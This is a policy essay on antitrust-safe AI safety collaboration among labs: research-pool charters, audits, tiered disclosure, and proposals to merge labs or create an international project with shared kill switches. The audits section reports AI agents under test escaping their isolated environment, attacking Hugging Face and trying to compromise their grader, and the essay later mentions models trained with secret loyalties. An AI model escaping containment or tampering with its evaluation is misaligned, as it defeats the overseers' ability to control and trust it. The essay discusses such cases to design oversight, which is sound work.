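A plan that leaves prices, research budgets and release dates to each lab could satisfy the Justice Department and still lead to collusion later, because members can sometimes earn more by coordinating than by competing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information, keep making their own decisions, adopt rules on participation and governance, and consider whether they are excluding anyone. Each of these rules can also reduce safety, since limiting contact between labs may keep a warning from the lab that needs it.

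### Limits on what members do together

Limiting the pool's scope to safety research keeps it from turning into joint product development. The people running it would approve a project only if they expected it mainly to produce a test, a safeguard or knowledge of how models fail. Members could evade the limit by describing capability work as safety work, and the description might be partly true because the two overlap. A very strict limit would also exclude valuable research. OpenAI's results suggest that reasoning made its models both safer and more capable, and a ban on anything useful in a product would have excluded that work.

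A ban on discussing prices, sales and release dates would hinder the pool's work much less, because researchers don't need rivals' prices or sales figures to test a model for deception. Release dates are harder to keep secret, because the pool can't schedule a test of a new model without knowing roughly when it will be ready. The lab could tell only the person who runs the schedule, but it could still reveal its plans by asking for its chips back in a particular month. Members could avoid such requests by contributing money instead of chips and having the pool rent its own cluster. A single connected cluster could also run larger experiments than separate batches of chips in three labs' data centres.

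Licence fees are a less obvious way to fix prices. In the earlier market, where the price is 80 minus total output, two firms that make each unit for 20 sell 40 units at a price of 40. Suppose both need a safeguard that their pool owns. They pay the pool 30 for every unit they sell and split its income equally. Half of each payment comes back to the firm that made it, so an extra sale costs that firm 15 more than before. The two firms now sell 30 units at a price of 50, which is what a monopolist would charge. Each firm's profit rises from 400 to 450, although they never discussed prices. A pool should therefore license its safeguards free or for a flat fee that doesn't depend on sales.

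Members also need the freedom to do rival research, publish their own data and install any safeguard without asking the others. The carmakers' agreement denied them some of this freedom, and the most reluctant company could hold back the others. A written right to act alone may not be enough if members move all their safety researchers into the pool and have nobody left to work independently. A drawback of this right is that a lab can share its weaker ideas and keep its best one to itself. Labs will also repeat some work, though some repetition is useful.

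### Who runs the pool, and what they know

If one of three labs ran the shared cluster, it would see what the other two were testing and could put its own projects first. An independent operator can choose and schedule the work instead. In 1997 the Justice Department cleared a patent pool for MPEG-2, a video compression standard, in which an independent expert decided which patents belonged and anyone could get a licence on the same terms. But an operator that has to ask the labs for money every few months won't stay independent for long, so members should pay for the whole term in advance.

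An operator also separates the labs' researchers from one another. Felstead favours direct work between labs because it allows "a hands-on exchange of technical expertise", and the people who understand a frontier model best usually work for the lab that built it. The operator can borrow them, but then it needs a firewall, meaning rules that keep pool staff apart from the people who plan members' products. Borrowed researchers would lose access to their employer's commercial plans and wait before returning to capability work. A six-month wait seems reasonable if Goldstein and Salib are right that followers are about six months behind the leaders, because much of what the researchers had learned would be out of date by then.

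Information gets past a firewall when colleagues talk. Firewalls also burden small labs, which may have only a few people who can do both safety and product work. They can delay urgent warnings, especially if a lawyer has to approve every conversation. That requirement would be hardest on start-ups, which, as Just Security points out, have fewer resources for legal reviews. The firewall therefore needs an exception that lets researchers report a dangerous flaw first and record the conversation afterwards.

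Outside directors protect against decisions that suit all the members but harm everyone else, such as shelving an expensive safeguard. For this to work, they need a majority when the board votes on admissions, publication and renewal. Members could still choose friendly outsiders or tell them very little, so universities, insurers or a public standards body should make the appointments, and the directors should be able to question the operator's staff directly. These rules would slow decisions and mean that a few more people know about dangerous findings.

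### Who can join and use the results

The Associated Press, a news cooperative, once let its member newspapers obstruct applications from local competitors. In 1945 the Supreme Court upheld an order against this. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it couldn't consider whether an applicant would compete with them. A safety pool could adopt the same rule, which would block the most direct way to shut out competitors.

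Fair terms also depend on how much a new member must contribute. If every member owed 10 units of compute, lab D, a start-up with 20 units, would have to give up half its compute. If every member owed 10% of its compute instead, D would contribute 2 units, about 6% of a 32-unit pool, and get the pool's findings. The larger labs might resent this, but they benefit if a small lab with a powerful model learns how to make it safe.

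Members could still keep D out by setting security requirements that only a large company can afford, or by taking a year to answer its application. Some security requirements are necessary, because every new member is another place from which someone could steal a model. A pool open to foreign labs would also face legal risks over export controls and trade secrets, both of which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists among the risks of agreements to slow development.

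Publishing results removes most of the advantage of membership. Singh warns that a court could treat Project Glasswing's members-only access as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. A pool could avoid much of that legal risk by publishing its findings within a fixed time and licensing its tests and safeguards to anyone. Members might nominally comply by releasing a vague summary without the code, so the rule should require enough detail for another team to repeat the work. Publication also creates safety risks, because attackers can read the findings and a lab can train its model to pass a published test without making it safer.

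### Ways to end a pool

An expiry date makes members justify the pool again once its record is known. The carmakers' patent agreement had run for 14 years when the government settled its case. Members could still renew the pool as a formality, so they shouldn't control the renewal vote.

A short term for the pool can be dangerous. A one-year pool that started at the end of month 4 of Gan's 18-month takeoff period would close at the end of month 16, in the middle of the most dangerous stretch. A two-year term with a public review after the first year would avoid this. Some duties, such as keeping secrets and passing on warnings, should continue after the pool closes.

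Competition agencies can already sue, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a two-year pool. Members could agree in advance to suspend any joint activity that the Justice Department or the FTC objects to, and dispute the objection afterwards. They could evade this rule by hiding the activity, which is one reason to have auditors who report directly to the agencies.

Officials with the power to suspend a project might stop a useful one because they don't understand the danger it addresses. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted argued that the agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The power to suspend should therefore cover joint projects and commercial conduct, but not warnings or steps to secure a dangerous model.

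### What meters can show

Without reading anyone's code, the operator of a shared cluster can measure how many chips each job uses and for how long, how much electricity they draw and how much data passes between them. A cloud company's billing records show the type of chip, the size of the cluster and the hours rented.

These records put an upper limit on how much computation a member could have done. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in an efficient training run, so 1,000 of them perform about 10^24 in 30 days. California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many, so nobody could have trained a model that reached the law's threshold on those chips in a month.

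Training a model and serving it to customers produce different patterns of network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates, so traffic inside the cluster stays heavy for days or weeks while little goes in or out. When a model serves customers, small groups of chips work separately, and traffic in and out of the cluster rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, is harder to distinguish from serving because the chips spend much of their time producing answers, as they would for customers, but those answers stay inside the cluster.

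The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. This is a good argument against relying on satellites, but it is weaker for a pool, because the operator can put meters inside the building.

Meters are much less useful for telling safety research from capability research. Researchers might train a large model with a flaw in it to test whether a method detects hidden flaws, or train a model of the same size with a new technique to test whether it improves coding. Both jobs could use the same chips for the same number of hours. To tell them apart, somebody has to read the code and the data and ask what the researchers will do with the result, and that person will learn things that members want to keep from each other.

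It is easier to check what leaves the cluster. If the operator lets out reports, tests and safeguards but no trained models, a member that disguises capability work can take away only what its researchers remember. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also set limits that countries could check. According to The New Indian Express, it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. A pool can likewise set firm limits on chips, hours and exported models, but it needs another way to judge a project's purpose.

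### Audits, and who pays for them

Auditors can make that judgement for a sample of jobs. Suppose 5% of the pool's compute goes to disguised capability work, and the auditors pick 40 jobs at random, weighted by size. If they recognise every disguised job they sample, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 64%. Members can make recognition harder by splitting a project into innocent-looking pieces, so the auditors need the power to trace related work across jobs.

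They also need records that the models can't alter. In July 2026, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. A safety pool would run risky tests like this on purpose, so it should keep its logs on machines that the models under test can't reach.

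There are few possible auditors, and critics already question their independence. An opinion article in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, alleges that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm that expects years of fees from a lab has a reason to avoid upsetting it, though neither claim shows that an evaluator has softened a finding. The pool should pay its auditor a fixed fee in advance, and the outside directors should choose a new auditor every term.

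### Findings too dangerous to publish

Open membership and publication protect competition by spreading the pool's findings, but spreading a finding that explains how to get past every lab's safeguards is dangerous. Suppose each organisation that holds such a finding has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 organisations and 33% with 40. Secrecy lowers that risk, but it leaves outsiders unprotected and gives members something to sell.

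The pool could sort findings into tiers:

| Tier | Who gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Methods, general results, safeguards that still work when attackers know about them |
| Controlled | Any developer or evaluator that passes a security check, member or not | Test questions, code for safeguards, details of flaws that developers have fixed |
| Restricted | Named people who need it to fix the problem | Unfixed flaws, instructions that would help an attacker, results on unreleased models |

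Controlled access lets a pool share protection against an attack without revealing how the attack works. A small lab may not need those details if it can get a filter that blocks the attack, or if the operator tests the lab's model and reports only whether it passed. Controlled access also makes it harder for labs to train on the test questions.

The weakness of tiers is that somebody has to assign them. Members gain a commercial advantage whenever a useful finding stays restricted, and they usually know the most about how dangerous it is, so they can exaggerate the danger. An outside director who doubts them risks being blamed for an attack. Restricted findings would therefore tend to pile up. One remedy is to move each finding down a tier after 90 days unless the outside directors vote to keep it there and record their reasons. That works for software flaws, which developers can often fix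 in that time, but it works badly for knowledge about weapons, which may stay dangerous for decades, so the directors would have to keep renewing the restriction. Tiers also do little for a lab whose model nobody can secure with a filter. Such a lab might need the restricted details, but members would be least willing to share them with a lab that is careless.

### A charter for 30 units

The charter for the safety pool of labs A, B and C could be short:

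1. **Purpose.** The pool tests models for dangerous behaviour and develops safeguards. It doesn't develop products.
2. **Contributions.** Each member contributes 10% of its compute for two years, in chips or in money to rent them. It tells the auditor how much safety research it does on its own, and the auditor publishes only the total for all members.
3. **Operation.** An independent operator chooses the projects and runs the cluster. No member has a veto. Borrowed staff wait six months before returning to capability or product work.
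4. **Exports.** Reports, tests and safeguards can leave the cluster. Models trained there can't.
5. **Commercial plans.** Members don't discuss prices, sales, customers, training schedules or release dates. A member that needs to schedule a test tells only the operator.
6. **Independence.** Every member can do rival research, publish its own findings, install any safeguard and release any model without the others' consent.
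7. **Admission.** Any developer can join if it makes the contribution and passes the security check. A panel with no members' employees decides within 30 days, gives written reasons and ignores whether the applicant competes with a member.
8. **Results.** The operator publishes findings within 90 days unless the outside directors restrict them. Licences are free, and outsiders get fixes when members do.
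9. **Urgent danger.** The operator tells the developer immediately and the government within 72 hours. It doesn't arrange a joint delay.
10. **Control.** Outside directors hold most of the board seats. The auditor reports to them and to the competition agencies, which can suspend joint projects but not warnings.
11. **Expiry.** The pool closes after two years unless the outside directors renew it after a public review.

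### Lab B diverts compute

Researchers on loan from lab B use 3 of the pool's units for two weeks. They describe the job as a study of jailbreaks, but they are really comparing ways to train a model to write better code. The meters record a large training job, which is normal for this pool. If the auditors sample the job and read the code, they will probably see that it has little to do with jailbreaks.

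B can't take the trained model back to its own lab, but its researchers now know which method works best. It would be better for the operator to seal the result than to share it with A and C. Sharing it would keep B from gaining a lead, but three labs would then have a capability finding, which could bring dangerous models sooner. The operator should also make B replace the compute it used and extend the researchers' wait before they return to capability work. B should keep its access to safety findings, because losing it would make B's models more dangerous.

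B has an easier way to cheat, or at least to do less than the others expect. It can contribute its 10 units by taking 5 from customers and 5 from its own safety research. The three labs then have 40 units in safety research instead of the 45 they would have if each kept up its own work. The pool's meters wouldn't detect this because it happens in B's data centres. The auditor's published total for the labs' own safety research would fall from 15 units to 10, so A and C could tell that another lab had cut back, but not which one.

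A binding minimum for each lab's own safety research would be a stronger check than publishing the total. But to enforce it, the auditor would have to classify everything B does, and even Anthropic estimated its safety share from best-effort labels. A minimum would also let members tell each other how to use chips outside the pool, which is uncomfortably close to what the charter should prevent. Auditors can probably carry out the weaker check.

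### Start-up D is refused

Lab D offers 2 of its 20 units and applies to join. The panel refuses because D stores its models where too many employees can copy them. That could be a sound reason or an excuse to keep out a competitor, so the panel has to show that A, B and C passed the same check, and tell D what to change.

Refusals like this carry a legal risk because, as *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains, boycotts by competitors are usually illegal per se. A written security standard and a panel without members' employees would make the refusal easier to defend, as would the help D gets while outside the pool. Under the charter, D receives fixes at the same time as members. The operator can also test D's model on the pool's own machines and give D the result without sharing any secrets.

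The panel still has more reason to refuse D than to admit it. If it admits D and a model leaks, everyone will know who made the mistake, but if it wrongly keeps D out, D may fall behind and few people will notice. An appeal to the outside directors helps, but they might be just as cautious. The public review should therefore report how many applicants the panel refused, how long they waited and how many later got in. If no outsider has joined after two years, the pool's claim to be open will be hard to believe.

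### Lab C's unreleased model is dangerous

Lab C lets the operator test a model before release, and the operator finds that the model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The operator tells C immediately. It also gives the test to A and B, without naming the model, because their models might have the same problem. With only three members, A can work out that the model belongs to B or C, and it may guess that one of them is about to delay a release.

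The 72-hour deadline for telling the government comes from a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within that time. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

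C's model might meet that standard, but the bill is an early draft, and the charter can't give the government a power that Congress hasn't. If C decides to release the model anyway, A and B must not negotiate a joint delay, because that would turn the safety pool into an agreement to slow down. The charter's biggest gap is that the pool can find the danger and warn people who might act, but can't make C stop.

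The rules could let the operator announce that C's model had failed, which would give customers, insurers and regulators a reason to press C to wait. But labs that expected such an announcement might stop submitting unreleased models, and the pool could then test only products already in use, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. AI labs could copy the nuclear operators' confidential grades more easily than they could copy the regulator that backed up those grades. A sensible compromise is to keep a failure confidential while C works on it, and make it public only if C releases the model without passing a new test.

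### How published proposals compare

Abbott, writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, proposes that the agencies create safe harbours for several kinds of AI collaboration. The agencies would ordinarily leave a research venture alone if it stuck to research, testing and other work done before a product goes on sale. Its members would have to remain free to compete, accept only restrictions that the project reasonably needs, and keep unrelated sensitive information behind firewalls. For exchanges of information, he suggests safeguards such as independent administrators, anonymised data and access controls. A venture would lose protection if its members agreed on prices, output, wages or customers, or excluded rivals without a technical or investment-based reason.

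Most of these conditions are also in the charter, but there is an important difference in scope. Training a frontier model comes before its sale, so Abbott's research safe harbour could cover a shared-research pool as easily as a safety pool. His worry that legal doubt prevents some projects is fair for ordinary innovation, but it doesn't apply to research whose main danger is succeeding too early.

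He would also protect firms that jointly buy land, electricity and data-centre capacity, since he expects such projects to add capacity. He is probably right when no single firm would build the site alone, but not when the largest buyers buy together to push down chip prices.

The Banks–Schiff bill, the exemption that the U.S. Senate is considering, has a narrower scope than Abbott's proposal but fewer rules on how a pool must run:

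| Rule | Abbott's safe harbours | Banks–Schiff bill | Charter for the 30-unit pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research before products go on sale, including capability research | Six security risks | Safety research |
| Use of information | Firewalls for unrelated sensitive information | Each recipient sets up reasonable internal controls | Firewall, independent operator and export limits |
| Outsiders | No exclusion without a technical or investment-based reason | No boycotts under the exemption for information and assistance | Open admission and access to fixes |
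| Publication | Not required | Not required; notices of joint delays stay secret | Within 90 days, with tiers |
| Expiry | None | None | Two years |
| Stopping a pool | Agencies can challenge conduct outside the safe harbours | The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction | Agencies can suspend joint projects |

The bill's injunction clause could stop a pool whose findings made dangerous models arrive sooner. But the government would have to show a court the pool's overall effect on risk, and Gan's models suggest that estimates of that effect are uncertain. Firm rules on exports, admissions and expiry would be easier to enforce, because a judge can tell whether members broke them.

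Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation under European competition law, including information exchange, common standards and promises to help a rival, and suggest ways to reduce the legal risk of each. They think labs can structure cooperation so that it raises no serious competition concerns. Their analysis centres on Article 101, but they stress that a project which complies with it must also satisfy the rules on mergers, state aid and abuse of a dominant position. A pool that controlled the only credible safety test might break the rule on abuse of dominance, especially if it refused to test an outsider's model. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

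The European Commission's guidelines on common standards support several of the charter's rules. Under the guidelines, agreements on standards normally raise no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and access is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The charter's expiry dates fit less well with Hua and Belfield's longer-term proposals. They want companies to commit now to steps they would take only once AI is far more advanced, such as helping a rival that is close to building such AI, and a pool that expires after two years can't bind companies for that long.

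Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are more suspicious of the labs. They call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose structuring safety talks as a stopgap until Washington shows leadership. The charter is compatible with that view, since it relies on existing law. But a pool holds chips, models and dangerous findings, so it needs an operator and auditors as well as rules for meetings.

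Another approach is to protect collaborations below a certain size. In May, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations, according to AI Central. Agencies can apply such a threshold quickly once they have defined the market. It suits a shared-research pool, which harms competition more as more of the leading labs join. But a safety pool is most useful when every serious developer belongs to it, so a size limit would leave the most useful safety pools unprotected.

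Rules this untested might work better as agency guidance than as a statute. One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. The agencies could publish a model charter, review the first pool after a year and tighten whichever rules its members had evaded. But agencies can withdraw guidance abruptly, as they did in December 2024, and labs will hesitate to commit 30 units of compute for two years under rules that might not last that long.

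## Merging the labs into one project

A full pool would end both the race and the competition between its members. OpenAI's 2018 charter comes close to promising one. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project is about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for this promise and leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

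OpenAI doesn't say who would estimate the chance of success, and a competitor may hide its progress. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether that competitor is safety-conscious, and it has a strong commercial reason to conclude that the competitor isn't. Two labs can also both have a better-than-even chance. The promise applies only if the other project is ahead, so OpenAI could avoid the obligation by forecasting that it will win.

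The promise also depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. If OpenAI officially adopted that view, no other project could reach AGI first, and the promise would never apply.

OpenAI could keep the promise only if the other project agreed to accept its help, and such an agreement between rivals might be illegal. The rival might also refuse, since hundreds of new colleagues from a competitor are a security risk. The help could also be dangerous, because OpenAI would stop competing but the other project could go much faster unless the agreement limited how it used the chips. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, adding OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's would have given Anthropic about two and a half times as much as it had.

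The promise looks weak in late 2026, although OpenAI doesn't appear to have withdrawn it. In *Our principles*, published for the company in April, Altman (2026) expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The statement doesn't include the promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. On 30 November, OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI could believe that and still step aside in an emergency, but it doesn't sound like it is preparing to.

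### Four kinds of owner

Altman also discussed a merger more directly in October 2026, when he described three endgames for AI to OpenAI's employees, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported. He prefers the first, an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second is the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The main labs would merge, or channel their research through a single consortium that supplies models to participating countries, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. In the third, which Altman called "terrible", one company builds self-improving AI and uses its wealth to deprive every rival of chips.

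OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to promote, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). Altman acknowledged that the first two paths need large-scale coordination and said that OpenAI can't give ground to competitors for now (龙玥, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*). Every lab can say the same, which is a good reason to doubt that the labs will merge voluntarily.

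The second and third endgames both leave one developer at the frontier. They differ in who controls it, so the choice of owner matters a great deal:

| Owner | Who decides | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged company | Its board and shareholders | Fast decisions | It still profits from speed and ignores danger to outsiders |
| A venture owned by the labs | The member labs | Each lab keeps its other businesses | Members can use the venture to fix terms for everyone |
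| A public-private partnership | Governments and companies, under contract | State money and security | The government regulates a project it depends on |
| An international body | Member governments | No country decides everything alone | It needs a treaty and may be slow |

Merger law is a serious obstacle to the first two. Under their 2023 guidelines, the American antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if the merged firm would have more than 30% of a market and the merger would make that market noticeably more concentrated. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic account for 74% of the compute that the five largest American developers use. Compute isn't the same as sales, but it is hard to define a market for frontier models in which the three together would fall below 30%. They would probably need Congress to approve their merger, and Congress would have to decide what to ask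 for in return.

### A partnership of allies, in five phases

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership led by the United States that includes allied governments and private companies. The partners would share the cost of computing clusters, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and carry out frontier training at secure joint facilities. The plan has five phases:

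1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They run the pilot.
3. They increase their investment gradually, guided by what the pilot shows.
4. They fold in the remaining projects.
5. They make agreements with adversaries.

The partnership becomes a monopoly only in the fourth phase. Until then, it is one developer among several, and governments could stop at that point and keep a large public project alongside private ones. However, because the pilot comes before the monopoly, governments can learn from it whether the partners can build a model together and keep it secure, but not how they would behave without competitors.

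Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse. It ranks second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he sees no consensus among researchers on the question. They don't cover a private merger, because his private option is the current situation, in which several companies face market pressure. A merged company would face less of that pressure but would still have shareholders who want a return.

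Belfield expects the US government to notify and consult its allies, then make the final decisions itself. Allies that disagreed could withdraw, and some have strong bargaining power because ASML, in the Netherlands, and TSMC, in Taiwan, are essential for making advanced chips. The threat of withdrawal is strongest while the project still needs new chips. Once the project has a complete computing cluster and a very capable model, an ally that withdraws may lose more than the project does.

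Belfield's other proposals would make it hard for anyone to compete with the partnership. Under a chip treaty, countries could import advanced chips only if they had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Governments could also stop domestic companies that didn't comply from building up large clusters. Elected governments would restrict chips under published rules, which is a real improvement on Altman's third endgame, where a company takes chips away from its rivals for its own benefit. But a developer who thinks the partnership is making a terrible mistake might still lack the chips needed to demonstrate it.

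Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. In Gan's baseline, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, so governments that waited until it began to start building them would almost certainly be too late.

### Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad

The case for one project starts with the race between labs. In most of the models of racing described earlier, there is less danger with fewer competitors, and a single project would face no risk of another American lab releasing first. It could delay a model for six months of testing without losing customers. It could also apply the same security rules and safety tests to all frontier work, whereas several labs may each have their own. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided post about the dangers of a single project, accepts that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder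 to coordinate.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Teams inside the project could race each other for chips and promotion. Governments could also slow a race between separate labs by regulating them. And competition sometimes improves safety, because labs scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. So the fair comparison is between one project and several well-regulated ones, though nobody knows how likely good regulation is.

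A single project might also get further ahead of China, and a larger lead would give it more time to stop and test. Suppose three American labs would reach a dangerous stage in month 18 and a Chinese project in month 24. If the Americans merge and get there in month 14, their lead grows from 6 months to 10. But China might respond by merging its own labs. If that brought its project there in month 17, the lead would shrink to 3 months, and both countries would reach the danger sooner. (These dates are invented, but they show how much depends on China's response.)

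The merged project might not be faster, either. Forethought thinks that bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could offset the benefit of combined compute, and that China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If a government created the project to beat China, its leaders would also find it hard to explain stopping to work on safety once they were ahead.

Merging the labs would have a similarly uncertain effect on security. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10% chance a year of having its best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 27%, so a single project would be safer if its own chance were lower than that. A government could probably achieve this by concentrating its best protection in one place. But it could also help the three labs where they are, and if that cut each lab's chance to 4%, the combined chance would be about 12%.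 The single project would then need a risk below 12% while holding a more valuable model, which would attract more determined attacks. It could even be easier to break into than the separate labs if it grew to have more buildings and staff than all of them together.

Forethought argues more convincingly that merging the labs would protect against some thieves better than others. A single well-guarded project should keep its model away from criminals and small states, but China has far more resources, and would have a stronger reason to steal the model if it were the only one worth stealing.

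### Nobody left to catch a mistake

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in each other's models. A single project would have no comparable lab to check its models. Outside evaluators could test them, but they would depend on the project for access, and fewer people outside it would have experience building anything similar. If the project adopted a safety method that seemed to work but didn't, every frontier model would have the same flaw. Separate labs can share a blind spot too, but they have different managers and a commercial reason to look for each other's failures.

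The same lack of outside experts makes deliberate abuse easier. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Competing labs might notice this in a rival's model, and the rival's customers could switch. In a single project, the people best able to discover it would work for the organisation that trained the model.

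Forethought expects a single project to concentrate political power in several ways. It would control resources now spread across the labs, and without competitors it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also become closer to the government, because the president can supervise one project much more closely than five. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other. At the extreme, a small group that controlled both might seize power permanently, which would be a far more serious harm than high prices for AI products.

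This danger is Forethought's main reason for guessing that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though it stresses that the guess is very uncertain. The balance could change if one lab were about to pull far ahead anyway. Keeping the labs separate then wouldn't preserve competition for long, and a merged project with public oversight might concentrate power less than that lab's victory would.

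### Public ownership and competing sellers

Public ownership is the most direct answer to private monopoly profits. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that people also called for central control or ownership during earlier technological revolutions. But AI could be more dangerous than those technologies, so that history doesn't settle the question.

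A public owner could charge less and spend more on safety than shareholders would accept. But Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions and seizing them would provoke lawsuits. Public ownership also makes the political danger worse, since the government would both own and regulate the project. Voters could remove a bad government, unless the project helped it stay in power.

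Forethought suggests another approach, in which many companies adapt the project's models and compete for customers. This would keep some variety in products, but it wouldn't lower prices by itself, because the project could collect a monopoly profit through its licence fee. In the earlier market, where the price is 80 minus total output and each unit costs 20 to supply, a fee of 30 per unit would bring the price to the monopoly level of 50 and earn the project 900, even if competition left the sellers with no profit.

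A regulator could cap the fee. If the model cost 500 to develop, a fee of 10 would cover this exactly, because the price would be 30 and companies would sell 50 units. But the regulator would have to know that the model cost 500. If the project persuaded it that the cost was 800, the fee would rise to 20 and the price to 40. Regulators of electricity networks have the same problem, but they can compare one network with another, whereas this regulator would have no second frontier project to use as a comparison.

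Price rules also don't cover a model that the project keeps for itself. The project could sell last year's model cheaply to everyone and use a far better one internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. A regulator could order it to offer its best model to all sellers, but some models will be too dangerous to release widely, as Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be. The project would know more than anyone about how dangerous its model was, but it would also benefit from withholding it.

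A narrower project could reduce that temptation. It would only train the underlying models, and private companies would turn them into products. Forethought adds that governments could restrict the project's right to make money, advertise, lobby or invest in the media. However, as Goldstein and Salib observed, labs now get much of their progress from training done after the underlying model exists. If private companies did that later training, they would start a new race, and if the project did it, the project would again control the most capable systems.

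Forethought's broader objection applies to all these remedies. A company in a competitive market must keep serving its customers to survive, but a monopoly serves them well only while someone enforces the rules, and a very powerful project might be able to ignore the enforcer.

### Nine governments with keys

Dividing control between governments is meant to make the rules harder to ignore. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, a more favourable view than in the organisation's earlier note on a single Western project that might be wholly American. The 2026 paper proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation set up to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025)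 prefers this model to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing labs to do the work. Countries that agreed to stop training their own frontier models would get cheap but restricted access and a share of the equity. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. Forethought intends the project to have a monopoly, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down or pause during the most dangerous stages.

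It might also speed up the earlier ones. Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and accepts that AGI would come sooner in exchange for more control over it. Whether that is a good trade depends on the project pausing later, since otherwise the merger would have brought the danger forward.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including what values to build into a model and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The second requirement may matter more, because the United States might be able to meet the first alone. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but couldn't vote with it, so unless the treaty fixed the American share of votes at 52%, the United States could end up with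 52 of 77 voting shares, which is just over two-thirds. It would still need five other founders to agree.

Forethought doesn't list prices among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently set them for everyone. The plan does more to limit political power. The project's data centres would have kill switches that leaders of all the founding members could use, and half would be outside the United States. The members would also encrypt each model, if technically feasible, and split it so that at least six founders would have to agree to unlock it.

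These are much stronger protections than a right to be consulted, but they still have gaps. A model has to be decrypted inside the machines that run it, so a government that seized a data centre might be able to use the copy running there until another member shut it down. If each of the nine governments can use the kill switches alone, any of them can stop the project by mistake or under pressure from an enemy, but if several have to act together, they may be too slow. Six governments could also agree to unlock a model over American objections, which Washington may find hard to accept.

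Sharing control of a merged project among governments doesn't restore competition in research. Nine governments could vote on whether to deploy a model and still all rely on the same scientists to tell them whether it is safe. The project could reduce this reliance by hiring two labs and paying each to find faults in the other's work. The labs would need separate managers and enough compute to repeat important experiments. They might also start racing for the next contract, so the project would have to reward them for finding faults as well as for building models.

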